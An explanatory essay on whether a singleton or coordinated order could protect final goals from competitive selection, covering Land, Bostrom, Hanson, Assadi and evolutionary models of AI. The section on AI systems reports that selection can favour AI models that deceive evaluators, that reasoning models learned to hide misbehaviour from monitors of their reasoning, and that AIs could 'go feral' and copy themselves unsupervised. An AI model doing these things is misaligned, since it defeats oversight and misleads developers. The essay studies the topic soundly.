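# Could a singleton or coordination protect final goals from competitive selection?

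## What is the dispute about selection and final goals?

Selection on goals happens when some goals help the agents that hold them grow or survive better than other agents, so that over time agents with those goals control more of the world's resources. These agents may be people, firms, states or AI systems. The goals spread in the same way as a heritable trait that helps animals leave more offspring.

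Accelerationists hold that technological and market competition should run unrestrained. Some of them argue that, whatever goals agents start with, long competition will leave only pure expanders, agents whose sole final goal is their own growth, power or intelligence. Critics reply that this holds only if competition continues, and that a single dominant agent, or a group of powers that jointly enforce limits, could stop it early and then keep almost any goal. Accelerationists respond that keeping a goal has a drawback, which may matter even to an agent with no rivals left.

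### Goals and intelligence

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, describes final goals as "the ultimate objectives" at which an agent aims. An instrumental goal is something the agent wants because it helps with another goal. In the stock example, an AI's final goal is to make paperclips, and gathering energy is an instrumental goal because its machines need power. If the AI found a way to make just as many paperclips with less energy, it would gather less.

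The two kinds of goal can be hard to tell apart from the outside. A paperclip maker and a pure expander might both spend their first century building power stations. The difference shows when the paperclip maker starts turning steel into paperclips while the pure expander keeps using it for power stations. Much of the dispute is about how much diverting that steel puts the paperclip maker at a competitive disadvantage.

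In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard statement of how goals relate to intelligence. His orthogonality thesis is that, in principle, an agent's intelligence places almost no limit on what its final goal could be. By intelligence he means roughly skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. A brilliant planner could therefore devote itself to counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to calculating the digits of pi for ever.

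Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple system might have no room for a very complicated goal, and a mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He treats the second case as a minor qualification, but the accelerationist argument relies on the same reasoning. Some goals reduce the intelligence of whoever holds them, so the goal and the intelligence don't last together. Accelerationists in effect claim that nearly every goal does this slightly, at least when there are competitors.

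This complaint differs from the more traditional one, that a sufficiently intelligent being would see what is morally right and act on it. Bostrom answers the traditional complaint by arguing that even if there are moral facts that would move any fully rational agent, a system could be superb at planning and still lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp them. His reply does not answer the accelerationists discussed here, because they do not expect intelligence to make anyone good.

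### Nick Land and the selection argument

Nick Land, the accelerationist behind the argument, is an English philosopher born in 1962. He taught at the University of Warwick from 1987 to 1998 and co-founded the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit there with Sadie Plant. The unit mixed French philosophy with cybernetics, science fiction and rave culture. In 1994 Land wrote, "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future", and d'Ancona opens the newspaper profile *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI* with that line. According to Palladium's *Make Yourself Human Again* (2023), Land's central project for three decades has been the relationship between capitalism and artificial intelligence, and how much human agency it leaves.

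Accelerationism includes more than Land's ideas. The critic Benjamin Noys popularised the name in 2010 for a line of French thought from the 1970s. A left-wing branch hopes to use capitalist technology to get beyond capitalism, while Land's branch wants the market process to continue regardless of what happens to the people in it. Land later moved to Shanghai and wrote against democracy and equality, which made him a founding figure of the reactionary movement known as the Dark Enlightenment. The Spectator's *In conversation with Nick Land, the ‘father of accelerationism’* reports that the technology investor Marc Andreessen lists him as a "patron saint". Effective accelerationism, a more recent and much more optimistic movement, expects unrestricted technology to solve human problems such as poverty and war, which Land does not promise.

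Land and Bostrom both accept that almost any goal gives an agent reason to preserve itself, acquire resources and use them efficiently. People in the field call these tendencies Omohundro drives, after Steve Omohundro, who described them in 2008. Bostrom regards them as instrumental goals, useful whatever the agent finally wants. Land argues against orthogonality by claiming that they "exhaust the domain of real purposes". Malcolm Pollack quotes the blog post in which Land says this in *Of Machines and Monkeys*. Land adds that every final value nature has produced began as an instrumental one and then overgrew.

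That last remark is about where goals come from, and it could be true without telling anyone which goals will survive. To get a prediction, one has to add competition. Put as plainly as possible, the argument then runs:

1. Agents with different final goals compete for the same resources.
2. Agents that put intelligence or growth first win, because every other final goal diverts some effort from winning.
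3. The losers disappear, dwindle or come to want what the winners want.

Therefore, in the long run, intelligence and growth are the final goals that exist.

Land himself never puts the argument this neatly. The closest recent statement is *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an April 2026 essay that defends his position in his opponents' vocabulary. Its central claim is that among agents that survive, improve themselves and compete, goals that work through intelligence "have a systematic Darwinian advantage". The essay argues that if this selection process has an end point, it is the improvement of intelligence itself, rather than human morality or paperclips.

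The phrase "intelligence or growth" is imprecise. Land thinks the goal that survives competition is intelligence. One commenter on the essay objected that ants do extremely well without much intelligence, and that where copying is quick and takes few resources, vast numbers of simple, fast-changing agents might beat a few very clever ones. If so, what survived would be closer to plain replication than to Land's ever-rising intelligence. The difference hardly matters to anyone hoping to preserve some other goal, since competition would wear that goal away in either case.

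Land also welcomes the outcome he predicts, but one can accept the prediction and be appalled by the outcome. The question about singletons concerns the prediction. The choice of paperclips as the example matters little. If the argument works against paperclips, it also works against human happiness, the survival of a religion and the protection of wild animals, because a pure expander has none of these goals either.

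### The reply

The usual answer goes after the claim that agents which put growth first will win. It can take the same form:

1. Putting growth first gives an agent a decisive edge only while there are rivals, free to take whatever a slower agent leaves or cannot defend.
2. A singleton, meaning a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, would have no such rivals. In a coordinated order, where several powers jointly enforce limits without merging into one, the members would stop each other from exploiting the edge.
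3. Either arrangement could form while agents with other goals still have the power to shape it.

Therefore, goals other than growth could go on holding resources for as long as the arrangement lasted.

A paperclip maker that uses half of its output to make paperclips grows more slowly than a rival that reinvests everything, and in a long race that may be fatal. Without a rival, it still grows more slowly than it could, but nobody can take advantage of that, and in the meantime it makes many paperclips, which is its final goal.

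The reply depends on timing. If pure expanders had already displaced everyone else, a singleton formed by the survivors would only preserve expansion. The reply therefore claims that a singleton could protect other final goals if the contest ended early enough, but doesn't predict that it will.

The essay defending Land calls lock-in its opponents' strongest argument, because an agent with a foolish goal might need to win only once. Lock-in is an event after which some important feature of the long-run future is largely settled. The essay then argues that even a victor would have to keep thinking hard to hold its position.

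### What counts as a singleton

The word "singleton" comes from set theory, where it means a set with exactly one member. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, applied it to a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". The agency's powers would include the ability to prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

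Whether something counts as a singleton depends on who else is close enough to affect it. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies or aliens were close enough to interfere with it. The universe could contain many singletons at once if they were too far apart ever to affect one another.

Within those limits, a singleton could take very different forms. It could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine powerful enough that nobody could threaten it or thwart its plans. Bostrom also mentions an "upload", a human mind copied into a computer, which enhances itself to superintelligence and takes over the world.

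Bostrom also describes two forms of singleton that need no ruler. In the first, all sufficiently advanced cultures come to accept basically the same values, and he is willing to count those values and everyone who holds them as a single agency in a broad sense. A world of pure expanders would not qualify merely because they all wanted growth, since each would want its own growth and they would be rivals. The second is a self-enforcing moral code, which might include a rule that followers favor one another. Once enough agents accept the code and can monitor one another well enough, holdouts benefit from joining, and the code may spread to everybody.

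Such a code is a borderline case between a singleton and a coordinated order. Bostrom counts it as a singleton only if it prescribes enough to produce coordinated, goal-directed behaviour at the level of world society. A treaty that forbade conquest but otherwise left its members to pursue their separate aims would probably not qualify, though it might still protect those aims from selection. Some versions of the reply to Land therefore do not need a singleton.

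A singleton's inhabitants could pursue conflicting goals, as the citizens of a liberal democracy do, and could decide its policies by election. A machine singleton might do little more than enforce a few background conditions, such as security, and be almost undetectable in daily life. In Bostrom's account, all forms of singleton can solve global coordination problems, such as arms races, a scramble to colonise space, and evolutionary pathways that lead to terrible outcomes.

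Bostrom says that a singleton could be good, bad or neutral. If one goes bad, he says, the whole civilisation goes bad with it, and there is no healthier society to overtake it or take in its refugees. A singleton that could protect human happiness from competition could also protect terrible goals.

### Possible, able to win, able to last

The paperclip maker has caused a good deal of confusion because people use it to make three different claims. The first is that a highly intelligent mind could have the goal of making paperclips. The second is that such a mind could win against rivals with other goals. The third is that it could still want paperclips after winning.

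Bostrom notes that his thesis claims only that such a mind is logically possible, and that actually giving a superintelligent system a chosen goal might be very difficult. Land's defender in the 2026 essay grants the possibility. The trouble starts when people move from what is possible to what we should expect. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people worried about AI do this. They can defend the claim that intelligence and motivation could vary independently, but they reason as if we should expect almost no relationship between the two. Accelerationists can make the opposite mistake by treating an argument that a paperclip maker would lose a long competition as proof that it could not exist.

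Whether a paperclip maximizer could beat its rivals depends on such things as how large a lead it starts with, how much making paperclips slows it down, and whether it can put off making them until it has won. The definition of intelligence doesn't settle any of these.

Bostrom gives a reason to think the winner of the competition would at least try to keep its final goal afterwards. An agent is more likely to achieve its present final goal if it still has that goal later, so it has an instrumental reason to prevent changes to it. He lists some exceptions. For example, an agent might take on a new final goal of honouring its commitments so that potential partners could trust it. That pressure should mostly disappear once an agent has no powerful partners left to reassure. But the winner might still fail to keep its goal. The essay defending Land describes real neural networks as "messy, physically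 instantiated kludges", poorly suited to guarding a fixed goal against drift.

Both sides accept that strange minds are possible, but they disagree about whether such a mind would beat its rivals and whether its goal would then last. A mind able to preserve its goal forever might be absorbed by a faster rival first. Another might win outright, then slowly change over a million years of repairs and copying until it no longer cared about paperclips. A coordinated order faces the same two problems in a different form. Its members must restrain the competition before the winners have emerged, and the restraint must outlast the circumstances that made them agree to it.

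## When does competition change which goals prevail?

Plenty of competition leaves goals exactly as they were. Two supermarket chains can undercut each other for decades while both want only profit, and whichever of them wins, profit is still the goal with the money behind it. For competition to change which final goals hold resources, five things have to be true:

1. Agents differ in their final goals.
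2. They pass their goals on to copies, children, successors in office or whatever else comes after them.
3. Their goals affect how fast they grow or how likely they are to survive.
4. There are resources that a rival can take, or can reach first.
5. The process goes on for long enough.

The biologist Richard Lewontin's conditions for evolution by natural selection are that individuals vary, that the differences are inherited, and that they affect growth or survival. None of these conditions requires genes, and Boudry and Friederich point out in *The Selfish Machine?* that languages, products and software can meet them too. How much selection harms the losers depends on whether rivals can compete for their resources and how long selection continues. For example, a slow-growing paperclip maker would keep its steel supply, however large its rivals grew, if they could neither take its steel nor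 reach unclaimed steel first.

Biologists have an equation that shows why inheritance matters. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives it as follows. Let z be any trait, say the share of its surplus that an agent spends on paperclips, and let f be the agent's rate of reproduction. From one generation to the next,

change in average z = Cov(f / average f, z) + average change in z between parent and offspring

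where the last average gives more weight to parents that reproduce more. This is the Price equation. If agents that spend more on paperclips reproduce more slowly, the covariance is negative and the average falls. If all agents spend the same share, the covariance is zero and selection does nothing. The other term covers whatever happens in copying, and disappears when copies are perfect.

An agent that copies its goal faithfully therefore protects it from drift, but also makes it heritable, which allows selection to act on it. Harris finds something similar for AIs that design their own successors. In that model, fitness can fall from one generation to the next, even towards zero, because a program may design worse programs. But if fitness has an upper limit and every AI has at least some minimum chance of starting a line of locked copies of itself, fitness converges on the highest value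 that any reachable program has.

### How small differences compound

Suppose two groups, A and B, hold resources R_A and R_B and grow at constant rates g_A and g_B. Over t years each group multiplies its resources by e raised to the power of its growth rate times t. Dividing one total by the other gives

R_A(t) / R_B(t) = [R_A(0) / R_B(0)] × e^((g_A − g_B)t)

Suppose A and B start with equal resources. A reinvests everything and grows by 3% a year, while B spends a third of its surplus on paperclips and grows by 2%. After 50 years, A has e^0.5, or about 1.65, times as much as B, and B still holds 38% of the total. After 1,000 years, A has e^10, or about 22,000, times as much as B.

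A head start for B only delays A's dominance. If B began with a million times as much as A, A would catch up in about 1,400 years. A smaller difference in growth rates also causes delay. If the two started equal and the difference were a hundredth of a percentage point, A would need 100,000 years to have 22,000 times as much as B. Even that is a short time for a civilisation that hopes to last as long as the stars, though it is very long for a human institution.

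Although B's share of the total has collapsed, after 1,000 years of 2% growth it has almost 500 million times the resources it started with, and it has been making paperclips throughout. Exponential growth also cannot continue for ever, because even a civilisation expanding at the speed of light gains resources only as a power of time, which is much slower. Once growth reaches that limit, A can increase its lead only by taking resources from B or by reaching the remaining ones first.

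Real growth also involves luck, so average growth can be misleading. A group that doubles in half of all rounds and loses 60% in the rest gains 20% a round on average, yet one good round and one bad one leave it with 80% of what it had. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) uses a model in which the type with the highest expected logarithm of growth wins in the long run. A pure expander that risked everything to grow faster could therefore lose to a more cautious paperclip maker. But a cautious pure expander would beat both, so this doesn't protect the paperclip goal in general.

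### Losing to agents that never take a day off

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) applies this reasoning to humanity's descendants. He imagines uploads that can copy themselves and buy mental skills from specialists. An upload that outsources arithmetic, language and eventually even decisions about its own life does better than one that does these things itself. The process could end in a rich, technologically advanced society with nobody conscious in it. In Bostrom's other scenario, the workers stay conscious, but competition leaves them no time for anything except dull, repetitive labour.

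Bostrom calls the agents that keep consciousness and hobbies "eudaemonic" and describes two ways fitness maximisers could outcompete them. The maximisers might gradually acquire everything the eudaemonic agents own, until the eudaemonic agents die out. Or the eudaemonic agents might survive without declining in number while their share of the world's wealth shrinks towards zero, like group B above. Bostrom regards even this milder outcome as a disaster, because the maximisers would use up matter and energy that could have supported better lives.

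Couples in rich countries often have far fewer children than they could support, so people today are not maximising their fitness. Bostrom attributes this to human desires not having adapted to modern conditions. Someone who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate sperm or eggs as often as they could, and hardly anyone does. The Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect opposed to birth control, averaged nine children per woman, so there is variation for selection to act on, but it acts slowly because human generations are long. Uploads could copy themselves almost at once, without a childhood, so selection could act on them much faster.

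Bostrom can't rule out that art, parties and jokes might survive among uploads because they are useful signals, but he doubts that this would protect much. A good joke may signal a good brain, as a peacock's tail signals its health. However, many such displays serve to attract mates, which uploads would not need, and an auditor could certify an upload's abilities more efficiently than artistic displays could demonstrate them.

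Bostrom also considers removing the variation that selection acts on. Error-correcting codes could prevent random copying mistakes, but new preferences might still emerge as agents learned and combined skills. In any case, some people alive now would happily make thousands of copies of themselves and give up leisure, and even a small minority is enough for selection to act on. One country could not solve the problem by subsidising hobbies at home, because countries that didn't would outgrow it. It might even foresee this and abandon the subsidies early. Bostrom therefore proposes a singleton as the remedy.

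He challenges the comfortable assumption that evolution tends to produce things worth having, but he does not predict either scenario. Whether ceaseless drudgery would be the fittest way to live remains an open question.

### The race for empty space

In the growth formula, the slower group at least keeps what it has. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) instead studies a race for resources that nobody owns yet. Colonists land at "oases", such as stars, build up resources there and then launch "seeds" towards oases further out. Whoever lands first keeps the oasis. Hanson assumes that colonists' values vary or can change, that colonies are free to act on those values, and that the wave of settlement lasts long enough for competition to select among them.

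Let G be the number of seeds that a colony can expect to deliver a distance x further out, a time T after its own founding. The speed of the frontier is the largest x/T for which G is at least 1. If a lineage at the frontier had G = 2, it could launch a little earlier or send its seeds a little further, accept fewer survivors, and still grow in number while pulling ahead of the others. Its descendants would become the new frontier. This continues until no surplus is left to trade for speed, and on average exactly one seed from each oasis survives to found another colony.

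Colonists who stop to build a lasting civilisation fall behind, so those who care most about staying at the frontier end up there. They don't need to attack anyone to do so. Colonists who fall behind by accident keep their ancestors' preferences, so they too want to move on rather than settle. Hanson compares this process to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks.

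The trunks matter for anyone with other goals, because a slower wave of colonists might follow and live on what the first wave couldn't exploit quickly. Hanson calls the neglect of such waves perhaps the most serious gap in the analysis. If a second wave set out from the same origin at 79% of the speed, it would cover about half the volume of the first, because volume grows with the cube of distance. The best resources would be gone, but this is a much smaller loss than the 22,000-to-1 defeat in the growth example.

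The model also requires many generations of colonists. *Space races* notes that Hanson's settlers make short hops, whereas a civilisation that sent probes over very long distances would have few generations between its origin and its furthest colony. Selection would then have little time to work. The model also assumes that the frontier has no enforceable property rights. Hanson (2008) later says that the mix of strategies and goals among our descendants depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era.

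### Assadi's "evolutionary future"

Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* calls the outcome that these models describe an "evolutionary future", in which competition pushes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. The definition covers both good and bad results, but it excludes competition that somebody sets up on purpose, as when a government lets firms compete for customers.

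Assadi's main historical example is the rise of agriculture. Farming produced more food from a given area of land than hunting and gathering, so farmers could support larger populations and tended to win conflicts with foragers over territory. Foragers moved away, died or took up farming. Early farmers were worse fed and had more disease than foragers. People choosing for the whole species would probably have rejected farming, but Stone Age humans had no way to coordinate across continents.

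The example is only partial evidence about final goals, because it shows competition replacing a way of life. A forager who took up farming to avoid starvation may still have wanted the same things as before, such as food, children and the company of relatives. Land's prediction requires competition to change those wants as well.

Competition has failed to remove many features of the modern world. Assadi mentions tight restrictions on nuclear power, and political constitutions and religious practices that have lasted without any obvious competitive advantage. This may be because many people now live far above subsistence and can tolerate inefficiency, and because technology changes conditions faster than selection can remove the practices poorly suited to them. If growth and invention eventually slow down, both protections would weaken.

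Assadi identifies three conditions, any one of which might let humanity avoid an evolutionary future. A world government could forbid practices that nobody wants but that bring a competitive advantage. Strong multilateral coordination could do the same by agreement. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, limited licences, drew lots for fishing spots, rotated through them, and enforced the scheme themselves. The third condition is a strong defensive advantage, where holding resources is much easier than seizing them. Foragers on the Andaman Islands kept their way of life for as long as farmers lacked the ships to reach them.

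These escapes, and several others that people have proposed, work by removing different requirements for selection.

| Escape | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Singleton | Rivals able to take resources or claim them first | Differences in goals among its own members |
| Coordinated order | The same, if members keep to the limits | Outsiders, and members who cheat |
| Strong defensive advantage | Rivals able to take what others hold | The race for unclaimed resources |
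| Perfect copying | New differences in goals | Differences that already exist |
| Agreement on shared values | Differences in goals | Drift after the agreement |
| Copying rivals' growth strategies | The effect of goals on growth | The moment when an agent starts spending on its goal |
| Settlement in a few long jumps | Time for selection to act | Whatever mix of goals set out |

Assadi turns the three conditions into a lower bound on probability:

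P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

If these had probabilities of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 (invented numbers), the chance would be at least 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.21, or 21%. This is a minimum because a world government might form and then collapse, or never use its power to restrain competition. The calculation also assumes that humanity avoids extinction and a takeover by uncontrolled AI in the meantime. A 10% chance of one of those happening first would lower the result to about 19%.

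Assadi concludes that dismissing the possibility of an evolutionary future requires very confident beliefs. That depends on what counts as dismissing it, since three probabilities of 0.37 are enough to lower the bound to about 5%. A more serious problem is that the bound assumes an evolutionary future is certain if all three conditions fail. If agents hardly differed in their goals, or the contest were short, unrestrained competition could still change very little.

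### Do AI systems meet the requirements?

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that AI development satisfies Lewontin's conditions and will therefore tend to produce selfish, power-seeking systems. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that it satisfies the conditions but reject the conclusion. Dogs also satisfy them, since they vary, inherit temperament and leave different numbers of puppies, yet breeders have made many of them meek and obedient by rarely breeding aggressive ones. Which traits selection favours depends on who or what does the selecting. At present, people decide which AI systems to build, keep and release.

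Inheritance is also messier in AI systems than in animals, because developers freely borrow one another's ideas and redesign whole systems at once. This makes it hard to trace a lineage along which a small advantage could build up. Commercial competition can also reward restraint. Aviation became safer under competition because passengers, regulators and courts punished airlines whose planes crashed. Boudry and Friederich add that "domesticated" AI systems are not necessarily safe, since an army could breed them to kill.

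*The Evolutionary Origin of Values (2026)* is too quick to draw the much stronger conclusion that nobody need worry about AI systems wanting to dominate humanity, since people select AI for usefulness. People select systems that look useful to them, and Harris shows that if deceiving human evaluators adds to an AI's reproductive success, selection will favour deception along with real ability. Lo and Zhao cite a case in which developers penalised reasoning models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning, and under strong pressure the models learned to hide it.

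Selection can reward deception even when no system plans to deceive in order to survive. Some variants may mislead the evaluator, for whatever reason, and score better as a result. Boudry and Friederich object that a system that conceals its selfishness to survive selection must already be selfish, so the argument from deceptive AI assumes what it sets out to prove. That objection applies only to planned deception.

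Recent work on reinforcement learning, in which developers strengthen whatever behaviour earns reward, shows the mechanism on a small scale. In a toy experiment in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training (2026)*, a trait that was not directly rewarded spread when it accompanied high-reward actions and declined when it accompanied low-reward ones. A trait that appeared in no action could not spread. *Beam Model Technical Report (2026)* uses an equation from population genetics to predict which behaviours will become more common in training, based on how common each is at the start and how much reward it brings. Its predicted reward gains correlated at 0.79 with the actual gains across 318 runs. Selection among one model's behaviours in training is very different from rival agents competing for territory, but these results do show that the outcome of selection depends on the variation present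 at the start.

That variation may be small. Frontier models cost so much to train, and build so heavily on their predecessors, that developers will only ever explore a tiny part of the enormous space of possible minds. The first superintelligence will probably be a recognisable descendant of Claude or ChatGPT, and the next few may well be imitations of it. Unrestricted competition among thousands of minds with randomly chosen goals, which Land's argument roughly requires, might then never happen.

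This is a good reason to doubt that selection will decide the goals of the first very powerful systems, but it gives less reason for confidence about what happens later. Small differences compound, and similar models can acquire different goals after deployment if they keep learning, or if people give them money and instructions to spread.

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks on one point, that selection could make AI systems as selfish as wild animals if they "go feral", copying themselves without human supervision and competing for computing power and money. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry likewise distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans control reproduction, from "ecosystem" ones, in which selection arises from an open environment. They want human control over AI reproduction to be "absolute and complete", according to HUN-REN, a Hungarian research network.

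Boudry and Friederich also expect superintelligent AIs to direct their own development instead of submitting to blind selection. Each AI may well do so, but an AI with rivals has to plan around them, and one that foresaw losing to pure expanders might decide to become more like them. So planning ends selection only if the AIs can restrain one another.

Lo and Zhao quantify the dependence on humans. In their model, an AI lineage, such as a family of models that share the same weights, can devote some of its effort to helping people. Helping slows its growth in normal times, but after a widespread failure humans prefer to restore the systems that helped. Suppose such failures strike in 5% of training cycles and helping reduces a system's growth by 20% in a normal cycle. If humans judge perfectly and offer no other reward, and the lineage cannot repair itself, then the lineage grows fastest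 when the share of helpful behaviour is 0.05 / 0.20, or 25%. That share drops to zero once the lineage can restore itself about a quarter as well as humans can.

Help that benefits every lineage equally gives the helper no advantage, however much humans gain from it. The change could also be fast. Lo and Zhao put a training cycle at three months to a year, which allows 25 to 120 AI generations for each human one. In their model, if humans impose helpful behaviour by restricting deployment, it gradually disappears after the restrictions end unless people keep rewarding it.

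## How would a singleton stop selection, and could one arise?

Which agents are fit depends partly on the laws they live under. A tax on one way of life and a subsidy for another change who can afford to multiply, whether or not anyone had evolution in mind when writing them. Bostrom's argument for a singleton is that someone should use such laws deliberately, and that nobody with rivals could afford to. It has five steps:

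1. Suppose that unrestrained competition would eventually replace eudaemonic agents (the ones that keep consciousness and hobbies) with agents that only maximise their own fitness.
2. Nobody can reliably stop fitness maximisers from appearing.
3. The remaining option is to change the rewards, so that eudaemonic agents do at least as well as the maximisers in some part of the economy.
4. Changing the rewards makes a society less productive, so a society with rivals will lose to those that leave the rewards alone.
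5. A singleton has no rivals.

Therefore, if the default path is bad, only a singleton could change it.

Bostrom thinks that trying to stop maximisers from appearing is hopeless as a main strategy, because it might require a completely static society that banned experiments, enhancement and social change. He also rejects the idea that fitter agents deserve to win. A plague that killed every mammal would have proved fitter than the mammals, but that would not be a good result.

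### Changing the rewards

The crudest policy would be to ban the practices that give maximisers their advantage, such as outsourcing most of one's mind to specialised software. A ban would waste resources, because outsourcing is the most efficient way to do many jobs. Bostrom prefers to tax outsourcing and subsidise eudaemonic minds. People would then still outsource the jobs where it saves the most resources.

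Suppose outsourcers increase their wealth by 5% a year and hobbyists by 3%, and each group owns half of everything. A tax that moves one percentage point of growth from the outsourcers to the hobbyists leaves both growing at 4%. The covariance between having hobbies and wealth growth in the Price equation is then zero, so selection against hobbies stops, even though the outsourcers are as productive as before.

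The policy does not have to get rid of the maximisers, because only those that reduce the total resources available to eudaemonic agents are dangerous. Many would be harmless, and some would be useful. For example, robots without consciousness might own property and still make the hobbyists richer if they added enough to total wealth.

Bostrom doubts that a free market, with hobbyists paying for their own hobbies, would be enough to keep hobbyists in existence. Governments today see no need to tax investment to make sure that people go on holiday, but hobbyists would face greater threats. Powerful maximisers might rob them, by force or by lobbying for laws that favour maximisers. Some hobbyists would become maximisers or have children who did, so hobbyists would dwindle unless at least as many agents moved in the other direction. There is also a free-rider problem, because even if a million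 people want hobbyists to exist in the distant future, each knows that one contribution makes almost no difference and spends the money on something else.

### Why a local policy fails

Suppose the country with this tax has a neighbour inhabited only by outsourcers. The neighbour grows at 5% a year and the country with the tax at 4%. After 500 years, the neighbour has grown by a factor e^5, or about 150, times larger than the country with the tax has. If both countries consisted of uploads that did everything a hundred times faster, this would take five years.

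The tax ended selection among the country's citizens but exposed the country itself to selection among countries. A ban on outsourcing would have the same problem, and probably a worse one, because it would slow growth more. If the same tax covered the whole world, no neighbour could profit from ignoring it. The world would grow at 4% instead of 5%, and the hobbyists would keep their half.

A strong defensive advantage would let the country keep its tax and its land even as its share of the world's wealth shrank, so the claim that a local policy must fail is slightly overstated.

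The claim that only a singleton could stop selection is also less demanding than it sounds, because Bostrom counts a stable alliance of leading powers as a singleton. He needs only an arrangement whose rules bind everyone who could otherwise profit from breaking them. He describes how one could emerge from a war. Unlike plants competing for the same soil, intelligent agents can form alliances, and advanced ones might be able to bind themselves to an alliance permanently. Some hobbyists would probably end up on the winning side, and they would survive despite being less efficient, because the other members could never turn on them. The winning alliance would itself be a kind of singleton, but Bostrom would rather create one without a war.

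### Competition within limits

A singleton could allow a great deal of competition. Firms could compete to make better robots and political parties could compete for votes, as they do inside countries now. But the singleton would have to stop competition from overturning its constitution. A firm might be free to grow by selling robots, but not by raising an army or making a billion copies of its owner.

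Bostrom points out that a singleton could let experiments go ahead and intervene later if one turned out badly, so it would not have to decide in advance which were safe. This assumes that the singleton would notice a bad development while it could still be stopped. A machine singleton might even run evolutionary processes on purpose to make its society more varied. This would still be selection, but the singleton would have chosen which traits were rewarded.

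### Is a singleton likely?

The singleton hypothesis is the claim that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. Bostrom calls this an open question but thinks it is more likely true than not. His main evidence is a historical trend. People lived first in hunter-gatherer bands, then in chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and have since added regional alliances and international organisations. If the trend continues, it will end with a single order for the whole world.

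Assadi finds a similar trend in biology, from single cells to simple multicellular organisms such as sponges, then animals with specialised organs, and then ant colonies and wolf packs. But Assadi also observes that no state has ever ruled the whole world, and no organism has included all of life, at least since life's beginning.

Neither pattern is strong evidence. A trend towards fewer and larger units could stop at two or three, and a world with two superpowers still has an arms race. The trend is also less steady than the list of stages suggests. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 now, largely because empires broke up. The absence of a world state for most of history is little guide to what is possible with satellites and AI because, as Assadi notes, the technology that a world government would need did not exist.

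New technology could make a singleton more or less likely. Bostrom suggests that surveillance, reliable lie detection, mind control, better communications and AI might help one form. Cryptography might hinder a singleton that relied on strong central control, since it lets people keep secrets from the authorities. His view that a singleton will "more likely than not" form is a personal judgement about all of this, made without a calculation.

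### Union by agreement

Governments might create a singleton by voluntarily giving up power to a common authority. Bostrom expects support for this to grow if arms races and similar problems become more obvious, especially after a catastrophe. Governments founded both the League of Nations and the United Nations in response to world wars.

The same two examples show how far governments are from forming a singleton. The two most destructive wars in history led them to create organisations that cannot force a great power to do anything. Assadi makes this point about global institutions in general. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, can help a country with civilian nuclear power and withhold that help if the country seems to be building a bomb. A world government would need to be able to enforce its decisions directly.

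Countries sometimes converge without any such authority. Many with very different political systems have similar rules on human cloning, and Hanson has suggested that national elites could gradually merge into a global elite that governs in practice. A new ideology could also create a political union, even if no current organisation looks capable of it. Assadi gives the example of someone in the year 600 wondering whether one state would soon control the Middle East and North Africa. They would probably have considered only the Persian and Byzantine empires, but Islam, which did not yet exist, went on to unite most of the region.

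### Uneven growth

A singleton could also form if one power became much richer than the rest. Assadi cites the Industrial Revolution as a precedent. It raised Britain's share of world output from about 1% to about 15% and moved the country from the margins of world politics to a leading position. A similar acceleration today might raise China's or the United States' share from about 15% to, say, 95%.

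That last figure looks generous. The ratio of Britain's output to the rest of the world's rose about 17-fold, and the same increase would take a country from 15% of world output to about 75%. Even at its peak, Britain did not rule the world, and other countries soon copied its machines. Growth could also accelerate in several countries at about the same time, which would leave the balance of power much as it was. A country growing at an ordinary pace could still overtake its rivals if they stopped growing for long enough.

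In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson examines whether the country that leads in AI could reach more than 99% of world output through economic growth, without attacking anyone. His argument depends on artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning AI and robots that can do both mental and physical work. Today an economy can't easily turn extra output into extra workers. With AGI it could, and the extra workers would produce still more output, so growth would speed up as the economy got larger. This premise is controversial because most economists do not expect AGI to accelerate growth significantly.

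Davidson illustrates it with the equation

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is a country's output at the start, Y(t) is its output after t years and k is a constant. Under this equation a country's growth rate is k times its current output, so a country twice as large grows twice as fast.

Suppose one country starts with 60% of world output and grows by 1% a year at first. Its share rises to 86% after 90 years and 98% after 99. The equation must fail before year 100, when it gives the leader infinite output, but the leader may already have almost everything by the time it fails. When growth rates are constant, a head start only delays the victory of whoever grows faster, but here the leader grows faster because of its head start.

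This would also give a large agent some room to pursue other goals. If the leader in this example spent a third of its surplus on paperclips, it would still grow as fast as a rival with 40% that reinvested everything, so it would never fall behind.

### What could stop the leader?

Trade is one obstacle, because countries that trade freely grow more as one large economy would, so what matters is the size of the trading bloc. The United States produces about 25% of world output, and if everyone got AGI at once, the countries producing the other 75% could trade among themselves and outgrow it. To outgrow the rest, a country or bloc therefore needs to start with more than half of world output. Davidson thinks reaching that share is plausible. He puts Britain's rise during the Industrial Revolution at eightfold, rather less than Assadi does, and calculates that a similar rise would give the United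 States about 70%. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

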